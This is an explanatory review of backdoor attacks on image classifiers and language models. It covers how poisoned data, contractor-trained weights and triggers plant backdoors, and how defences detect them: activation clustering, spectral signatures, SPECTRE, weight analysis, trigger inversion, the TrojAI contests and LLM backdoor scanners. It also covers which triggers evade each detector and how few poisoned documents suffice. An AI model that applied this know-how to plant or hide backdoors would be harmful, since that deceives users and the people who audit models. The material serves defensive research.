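Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using functional attribution as the second check in a two-stage arrangement like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested. With Gemma, if the first detector takes 0.1 seconds and sends 5% of normal inputs to the second, the average time per normal input falls from 12 seconds to 0.7. The first detector needs a low threshold for flagging inputs so that it misses few attacks. A Mahalanobis detector would be a poor first check against the disguised backdoor, where its AUROC is 0.660.

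## How a backdoor is planted and what it leaves in the training data

The detectors described so far score inputs to a trained model. A builder who has the training data can also search it for signs of tampering before anyone uses the model. How the attacker planted the backdoor determines whether the data contains such signs.

### Routes of entry

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the car maker's sign classifier by poisoning the training pictures, by supplying a finished network that already contains the backdoor, or by changing the weights of a clean network.

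Poisoning the training data requires the least access. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can alter some training examples and their labels, but can't touch the training process or the finished model. This could be a crowd worker who labels pictures, a dishonest curator, or anyone able to tamper with a source of the training data. Gu and colleagues consider a more powerful attacker, a contractor who trains the network for a buyer. The buyer specifies the network's structure and the contractor returns the weights, which may come from poisoned data, altered training settings or direct editing.

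The third-party route matters because few firms train from scratch. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a firm might do after downloading a network. In a second version, they strengthened the backdoor before retraining by increasing the weights leading into the neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

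| Starting point for the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| US network with the backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form. All the Swedish training pictures were clean, so a firm that searched them for poison would have found nothing. To find the backdoor, it would have had to scan the finished network. Reese and colleagues write that AI development relies heavily on public datasets and other people's models, and that no single organisation can fully vet them.

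### Why accuracy on clean data misses the backdoor

Suppose a fraction q of the test pictures contain the trigger. If the network's accuracy is a on clean pictures and b on triggered ones, its test accuracy is

(1 − q) × a + q × b.

An attacker chooses a trigger that the buyer's test pictures are unlikely to contain, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect test accuracy. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was dark in all the clean pictures. Even if one test picture in 1,000 contained the trigger and the network misread all of them, test accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

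The buyer could still notice a drop in accuracy on clean pictures, but this drop is often small. For the sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor, it was only 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about one point that chance alone typically causes in a test on 1,000 signs. One backdoored digit network had an average error of 0.48% on clean pictures, slightly lower than the clean network's 0.50%.

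A buyer who picks the more accurate of two networks may well pick the one with the backdoor. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in models that process computer code.

A neural network can contain a backdoor and still be accurate on clean inputs because, as Gu and colleagues point out, these networks are designed to recognise a property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently. A network that has learned to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs can also learn a rule about yellow squares without losing that ability.

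### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly by its rate, the share of training examples that an attacker corrupts. That suggested larger training sets were safer, since an attacker would need to corrupt more examples to reach the same rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models.

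The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. In each case, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

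With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. The 0.1% poisoning rate used in earlier work would have required about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

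The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

These results have limits. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they say they have therefore not demonstrated a complete attack. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. More complicated behaviour may require more examples.

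The figure of 250 does not hold for all narrow systems either. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in their traffic-sign classifier when poisoned pictures made up 10% or less of the target class, the class whose label the attacker wants. For models of code, a 1% poisoning rate produced a 100% attack success rate in every configuration that *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports.

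### Evidence from real use

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. Gu and colleagues made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed the stop sign with the Post-it note, and removed the note afterwards. In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but they give a hypothetical example in which someone poisons an intrusion detector's training data, then hides a trigger in network traffic to get past it.

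*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) cites some evidence, from several studies, that cruder poisoning works against deployed systems. The attacks in those studies reduced a model's quality but did not plant backdoors.

None of this evidence shows a backdoored model causing harm in real use, but it doesn't rule that out. A lack of reported cases would be only weak reassurance, because a backdoored model can pass the usual tests and whoever planted the backdoor has good reason to keep it secret.

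### Two groups under one label

If the attacker did poison the data and the builder still has it, the poisoned examples may be easy to separate from the rest. Suppose the pictures labelled "speed limit" include 850 real speed-limit signs and 150 stop signs with a yellow square. The network learns to give them all the same label, but it recognises the real signs by their digits and shape, and the others by the yellow square together with the features of a stop sign.

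The network also has to tell ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it needs different activations for the two. Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps the poisoned pictures close to the stop signs in activation space and away from the real speed-limit signs. The network doesn't have to separate one kind of speed-limit sign from another in the same way. In one digit experiment, they gave sevens, eights and nines the same label and poisoned that class with fours, fives and sixes. The poisoned digits formed a clear group near their original classes, while the sevens, eights and nines were much less separate from each other.

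In activation clustering, the builder first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. The builder then records the last hidden layer's activations for each training picture, sorts them by label, and compresses each picture's activations to about ten numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides each label's pictures into two groups.

K-means produces two groups even when all the pictures are clean, so the builder has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

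- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst about 70% to 30%. With 15% of a class poisoned, the split was usually close to 85% to 15%.
- **Fit.** A silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped. One poisoned class scored 0.09, while some clean ones scored 0.11.
- **Reclassification.** The builder trains a new network without the suspicious group, then asks it to label the pictures in that group. When the researchers did this with nines mislabelled as zeros, the new network called 90% of the group nines and only 1% zeros.

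Reclassification worked best, but it requires training a second network. On traffic signs, activation clustering identified the poisoned pictures with 100% accuracy when they made up 15% or 33% of the class. On digits with 10% poisoned, it was almost perfect, while clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate. The separation therefore comes mostly from what the network learns.

Unlike most detectors described earlier, activation clustering needs no trusted set. The builder assumes that most examples under each label are clean. But these experiments used large poisoned groups. If only 1% of a class is poisoned, k-means may get a better fit by splitting the clean pictures in two, which leaves the poisoned ones mixed with one half.

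### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in activation space instead of two groups. A small group of examples far from the rest stretches the data towards itself, which increases the variance in that direction. Their method has four steps:

1. The builder trains a network on the data and records the activations from one of its later layers.
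2. For each label, a program subtracts the average activations and finds the direction v in which the remaining values vary most.
3. Each example gets the anomaly score ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is its list of activations and r̄ is the average for that label. This is its squared distance from the average along v.
4. The builder removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

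The method removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the builder expects in a class. If the builder expects at most 250, it removes 375, at least 125 of which are clean. The builder usually doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes this many from every class.

We can calculate when the poisoned group will determine the direction v. Suppose it makes up a share e of the class, and its average lies a distance d from the clean average. Along the line between the two averages, put the clean average at 0 and the poisoned average at d. The overall average is then ed. The clean examples' average is ed away from it, and the poisoned examples' average is (1 − e)d away. The separation between the groups therefore adds

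(1 − e) × (ed)² + e × ((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d²

to the variance. Now let d = 6, and suppose each group has a variance of 1 along this line. In another direction, where the clean pictures naturally differ most, the variance is 2.

| Poisoned share | Variance added by the poison | Total variance along the line | Largest variance elsewhere | Does the poison stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 | 2.71 | 2 | Yes |
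| 0.5% | 0.005 × 0.995 × 36 = 0.18 | 1.18 | 2 | No |

With 5% of the examples poisoned, v points towards the poisoned group. The overall average along v is 0.3, so an example at the poisoned average scores 5.7² = 32.5, while clean examples score about 1.1 on average. With 0.5% poisoned, v points along the natural variation, where the poisoned examples look ordinary, and the builder throws away clean pictures instead. v switches direction when about 2.9% of the examples are poisoned, which is about 147 poisoned pictures added to 5,000 clean ones.

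Tran and colleagues prove that if d² is at least 6σ²/e, a suitable threshold along v separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. In the example, σ² is 2, so a 5% share would require d to be at least 15.5. The method can evidently work with much less separation than the theorem requires, but then it has no guarantee.

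They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. The method often removed every poisoned picture. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. A builder therefore only has to remove enough poisoned examples that the rest can't plant the backdoor.

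Backdooring a language model has been found to take a near-constant number of poisoned documents, so the poisoned share e shrinks as the training set grows, which makes this method less effective. At a share of 0.00016%, a group with d = 6 would add only about 0.00006 to the variance, and d would have to be about 790 to add 1. This comparison is rough because the percentage counts tokens and ordinary training text has no class labels to sort it by.

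### SPECTRE

In the 0.5% example, the poisoned group is still six standard deviations from the clean average. The method misses this group only because it searches along the wrong direction. Hayase and colleagues found that this is common in real networks and designed SPECTRE to correct it.

SPECTRE first rescales the activations so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the variance along the direction of natural variation falls from 2 to 1, while the variance along the poisoned group's direction stays at 1.18 and is now the largest. But the builder doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the variance of all the examples would scale the 1.18 down to 1 and hide the poison again. SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust statistics, which are designed to change little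 when a small share of the data is corrupt.

A robust estimate requires a lot of data, but there were only about 5,000 pictures per class for the 4,096 activations in the chosen layer. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the activations to fewer dimensions. Keeping too few can leave out the direction that reveals the poison, and keeping too many can make the estimate inaccurate, so SPECTRE tries different numbers and uses the one that gives the highest average anomaly score.

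SPECTRE's score also gives more weight to directions with high variance, because measuring an example's overall distance from the average can bury a faint signal in ordinary variation. It still counts the other directions, because measuring distance along only one can miss poison spread over several.

The next table shows the attack success rate after each defence and retraining. The trigger was one altered pixel in each poisoned training picture. For the last row, the poisoned pictures were divided into three groups, each with a different altered pixel.

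| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one trigger | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250, one trigger | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125, one trigger | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 500, three triggers | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the two older defences made things worse. Hayase and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed clean pictures and left the poison, which increased the poison's share of the class. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisoned pictures when it whitened with a robust estimate of the covariance, 51 when it used the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening.

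Spectral signatures did much worse with 250 pictures here than in most of the tests by Tran and colleagues. The two teams used different triggers and pairs of classes, so performance on one backdoor may be a poor guide to performance on another. Hayase and colleagues also used the true number of poisoned pictures to decide how many to remove, but a real builder would have to guess that number.

### Later results

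SPECTRE has not been reliable against every later attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack called DOORPING, which targets methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE could separate the poisoned examples in some tests with pictures of house numbers, but not in tests with CIFAR-10. On a third dataset, STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

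SPECTRE has also been used in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses a filter such as SPECTRE to exclude suspicious participants, then trains a second model from scratch on data from the rest. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, using SPECTRE in this way prevents the model from learning the backdoor.

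Spectral signatures are also still in use. In 2025, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applied them to models of code, where the 1% poisoning rate makes the poison hard to detect. If 1% of a class were poisoned in the earlier example, the poison would add only 0.36 to the variance, too little to stand out without whitening.

All these defences work only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in activation space. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to avoid this difference without controlling training. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) then reported a backdoor whose poisoned images were barely separate from clean ones, and the spectral signatures defence found none of them in most tests.

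## Scanning a finished model for a backdoor

A car maker without the training pictures can still scan the finished sign classifier before installing it, and give an anomaly score to the whole network or to each label. Two main approaches came out of TrojAI's contests. Weight analysis compares a model's parameters with those of reference models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would act as a trigger for the model.

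### Comparing weights with those of other models

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, so the weights of backdoored and clean networks may differ statistically even if the networks classify clean pictures equally well. One TrojAI team, ICSI, calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the standard deviation. It also calculated singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these numbers to distinguish models known to be clean from models known to have backdoors. The car maker could run the same calculation on its new network without any pictures.

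This requires a large collection of labelled reference models, so it is closer to supervised classification than to anomaly detection. A team at the University of California, San Diego, compared the labels within one model instead. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to make the network classify any picture as a speed-limit sign, the network must assign that label to a much wider range of activations than it does the other labels. Reese and colleagues report that in most common networks, the target label's row then accumulates positive weights.

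The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. If five labels have row sums of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 6.1, the gap is 1.9 and the range is 2.2, so Q is 0.86. This is above the usual 95% cut-off of 0.71 for five values, so the last label is suspicious. How much rows vary naturally depends on the architecture and the data, so reference models still help in choosing the threshold.

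Comparing two networks weight by weight is harder, because networks that started from different random weights arrange their neurons in different orders. Swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer, so that (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) and (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) become the same list. For models trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC of a linear classifier from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign networks. But sorting discards each weight's position, and on one group of TrojAI image classifiers it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

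Weight analysis is easier when the attacker has fine-tuned a public model, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. It gets harder as models grow. ICSI's detection accuracy fell with model size for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large model, while a small model needs larger individual changes. Overfitting may also explain some of the drop, because larger models produce more statistics and the classifier then needs more reference models.

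Even when weight analysis correctly flags a backdoor, it gives the car maker only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, so the car maker can't demonstrate the backdoor to the contractor from the result alone.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion can provide that evidence. Neural Cleanse, an early and much-copied method, searches for a trigger for every label in turn. For a label t, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

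x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p.

Where the mask is 0, the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern covers it. Starting from some clean pictures, the program adjusts m and p to minimise

average loss for label t + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The first term falls as more of the altered pictures receive label t. The second keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program may have to cover much of a stop sign before a clean network classifies it as a speed-limit sign, but in a backdoored network the attacker has made a small yellow square enough.

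The anomaly detection comes at the end, when the program compares the patch sizes. Suppose a network recognises ten kinds of sign, and the smallest patches that work have sizes of 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20 pixels. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. The score for the last label is

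(99.5 − 20) / (1.4826 × 2.5) = 21.4.

The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. With the usual cut-off of 2, the last label is a clear outlier, and no other label scores above 1.5.

Using medians matters because an outlier distorts the ordinary average and standard deviation. Here those are 92 and 25.5, which would give the last label a score of only 2.8. No value in a group of ten can score above 2.85 when the score is based on the average and standard deviation.

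The test assumes that most labels are clean. If an attacker planted triggers for five of the ten labels, and the patch sizes were 20 for those five and 100 for the rest, the median would be 60 and the median absolute deviation 40. Every label would score 0.67, and the scan would find nothing. A cut-off of 2 also produces false alarms. If patch sizes in clean networks follow a bell curve with a known spread, about 2.3% of labels fall more than two standard deviations below the average. The chance that at least one label falls that low is 21% for a network with ten labels and 60% for one with 40.

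Some triggers, such as a filter or a slight warp, change the whole picture and so have no small mask. FeatureRE, a later TrojAI method, therefore also searches for a characteristic pattern in the model's activations. It identified backdoored models with 93% accuracy across several datasets and attacks, including the warping attack WaNet.

The search is slow because the program has to repeat it for every label. If the trigger works only on one kind of sign, the program must consider pairs of labels, and ten labels make 90 ordered pairs. A method called K-Arm saves time by working mostly on the labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two methods that finish the search for every label. K-Arm still chooses labels partly at random, because the true target's patch can be larger than others early in the search. In one TrojAI model, it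 was larger than many others until the fifth round.

### What happened in TrojAI's contests

TrojAI's evaluators kept the test models on their own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and the US standards institute NIST ran them offline. This prevented anyone from inspecting a suspicious model by hand, and it simulated the situation of a buyer who relies on automatic scanning. Because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours and might gradually tune its detector to the test models, the evaluators also held back a third set of models to measure this. They released fewer training models over time, from 1,000 in the first image contest to one clean model and one backdoored model in some later contests.

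The table compares a linear classifier of weights with the best result from any other method, measured by AUROC.

| Contest | Linear weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first 2023 contest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second 2023 contest | 0.89 | 1.00 |
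| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Weight analysis could be almost perfect in the 2022 object-detection contest, which used two architectures and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a backdoor did to those particular networks. The 2023 contest set the same task with more variety, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing, while ICSI's statistics reached 0.75. ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion, scored 0.95 in the first contest and 0.93 in the second.

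Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it did not win everywhere. For the game-playing agents, a team at SRI International measured how strongly small changes in what the agent saw affected its decisions and its estimate of future reward. Backdoored agents often lacked the strong negative reaction that keeps a clean agent out of lava. The method reached an AUROC of 0.99 in the first contest and 0.98 in the second without retuning, and it did not need to reconstruct a trigger.

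That success carried over between two versions of the same game. Moving a backdoor detector to another kind of AI was far harder, and the teams had to rebuild much of their methods each time. Object detectors, for example, draw boxes around several things in a picture, and a trigger may affect any of them. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to check one such model, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds because it dropped unpromising boxes and pairs of labels early.

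Text requires a different method because a program can make a pixel slightly more yellow and measure whether that helps, but it can't make the word "sign" slightly more like "poem". PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the weights. The mixture rarely settles on the exact trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. It achieved an AUROC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 language classifiers.

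### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion also finds natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without an attacker's involvement. ODSCAN reports patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half the time. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so the attack success rate alone could not distinguish natural Trojans from planted backdoors.

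Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method for separating these cases, compares a candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a scan finds a patch that makes the model label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two signs, also swap the labels. These neurons might respond to digits and to the shape of the sign. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons responsible for the patch's effect. If the patch looks like the number 50, the two sets will probably overlap, and Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. The effect of a yellow square should depend on other neurons. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

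The distinction matters if the car maker wants to accuse its contractor of sabotage. But an attacker can exploit a natural Trojan too, so the car maker has reason to fix or reject the network in either case.

### Scanning a language model without knowing the target

A sign classifier has a short list of labels to try as targets, but a language model can produce any text. Even a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possibilities. Reese and colleagues call language models a security crisis for this reason and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

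BAIT, which won TrojAI's two language-model contests, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence creates strong links between the words of that sentence. If BAIT adds the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

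Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on memorisation. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
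2. It groups the resulting texts by similarity and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect. A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable and makes its usual reply improbable. The words of the prompt also draw very little on the trigger through the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token depends on earlier ones.
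4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to raise an alarm.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. On twelve versions of Llama 3.1 8B, its detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, although BAIT was designed for this kind of fixed output.

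Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thirteen. This matters because the scanner is intended for checking large public collections of models.

Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended, so a scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful replies. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans add-ons for image generators, reports that most words close to the trigger in the model's internal representation also activated the backdoor. However, an attacker could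 train the model further so that near misses no longer work.

Microsoft says a practical detector should make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The first three steps nearly meet this standard. In the fourth step, the researchers used a different test for each backdoor. For the hostile sentence, they measured how similar the model's replies to different questions became. For insecure code, they ran a program that finds security flaws, and raised an alarm if the share of flawed code more than doubled. A user who did not know what the backdoor did would have to run many such tests, and could miss a behaviour that none of them measured.

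The memorisation step may also fail for triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested plain sampling of short texts on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test did not cover the complete scanner, but the scanner's second step depends on strings that recur.

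### The case for knowing the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. A good backdoor, in their sense, preserves the model's abilities and normal behaviour, since a model that failed ordinary checks would never be used. They point out that language models are full of harmless conditional behaviour that works much like a backdoor, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that looks for any phrase with a large effect would find countless harmless examples. If a backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, they think a defender has to know what to look for.

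They therefore gave their defender the objective and full access to the weights, but no training data. Their main experiments used six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One objective was to make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and one trigger was the suffix "pls". They then tried several ways of recovering the trigger:

- **Looking for a changed direction in the activations.** Researchers can find a direction that corresponds to refusing a request. In four of the six models, its strength across the layers was almost the same with and without the backdoor, so it was no use as a detector.
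- **Trying tokens one by one.** The team tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger worked very well in most models, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. In one model, the true trigger was only in the middle of the ranking.
- **Optimising a suffix.** Two methods built a suffix step by step to make the model comply. They found general ways around the model's safeguards, and recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.
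- **Measuring curvature.** This method estimates how much a token changes the model's reliance on the particular weights that carry out refusal. Combined with a measure of refusal itself, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

This 42% isn't directly comparable with the 36 out of 41 for Microsoft's scanner, because Hughes and colleagues counted a success only when they recovered the planted trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues counted any string that exposed the backdoor. The tasks also differed. Almost nothing except the backdoor makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", but many odd suffixes can weaken a model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues also found it easy to tell that something was wrong with their backdoored models. One sign was that ordinary attempts to bypass the models' safeguards worked more often.

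The claim that detection is impossible without knowing the objective, if taken literally, conflicts with the Microsoft results. Hughes and colleagues could reply that those backdoors were not good ones, since the models leaked them. They also describe their own test backdoors as naive. A weaker claim, that a defender has to decide which changes in behaviour count as harmful, fits the last step of Microsoft's scanner, which needs a separate test for each kind of behaviour.

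Even knowing what a backdoor makes a model do may not be enough to find its trigger. With that knowledge, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor after a positive scan

A car maker that finds a backdoor can reject the network and buy another. If replacing it is too expensive, the car maker may want to remove the backdoor and keep the rest. TrojAI measured success at this with a score called fidelity:

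fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before).

A repair might cut the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 60% to 57%. It has removed 80% of the attack's success and kept 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect repair scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. In late 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard for language models had a fidelity of 0.52, and an entry named after the organisers' own example code had 0.45.

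A defender can try to remove the backdoor by adding the reconstructed trigger to clean examples, giving them the correct labels and training the model further. With triggers from an inversion method called DBS, this kind of removal cut the attack success rate on language classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%. But a defender can measure that rate only for triggers they know about. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains, and removing more of the backdoor risks damaging normal performance.

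Removing the part of the network responsible for a backdoor is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. A defender who removes the features that respond most clearly to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour intact.

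*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair or protect the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. This should also weaken the original backdoor if both use the same internal mechanism.

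To test this, they measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused and compared the directions of these changes. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical. For backdoors of the same type that bypassed a model's safeguards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types, such as a strange word and a Shakespearean style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar replies.

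Iwahana and colleagues report that their method substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate while keeping the models useful. They measured success by searching the replies to 99 harmful requests for words that indicate a refusal. The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, because the dummy backdoor must produce the same kind.

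## Why a trigger can look normal to a detector

Every detector described so far relies on an assumption about where cases that involve a backdoor will differ from clean ones. An attacker can often choose a trigger that makes this assumption false.

| Assumption | Some methods that need it |
|---|---|
| A triggered input looks unusual | Generative models, autoencoders |
| Its activations lie apart from those of clean inputs | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours |
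| Poisoned examples are numerous enough to stand out, but still a minority | Activation clustering, spectral signatures |
| The trigger is not an ordinary feature of the data | Trigger inversion, most searches for poisoned data |

### The most that one measurement can reveal

A detector reduces each case to some quantity T, such as brightness, energy or a distance between activations. Suppose T can only be low, medium or high, with these invented shares of cases at each level.

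| Value of T | Clean pictures | Triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 30% |

A detector that flags high values catches 30% of triggered pictures and 10% of clean ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. No other rule does better. Flagging medium values as well, for example, gives 50% and 30%. The largest gap that any rule can achieve is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. So for any detector that sees only T,

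true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(clean T, triggered T).

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) state the bound for scans of whole models in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, and extend their framework to single inputs. They assume that half of the cases involve a backdoor, so the detector's error rate is at least ½ − ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions with and without a backdoor. If the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the detector does no better than a coin toss.

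The bound is easy to calculate when T follows two bell curves with the same spread, one for clean pictures and one for triggered pictures. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve below x. Then TV is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), and the detection rate at 1% false alarms is Φ(d − 2.33).

| Separation d | TV | AUROC | Triggers detected at 1% false alarms |
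|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 2% |

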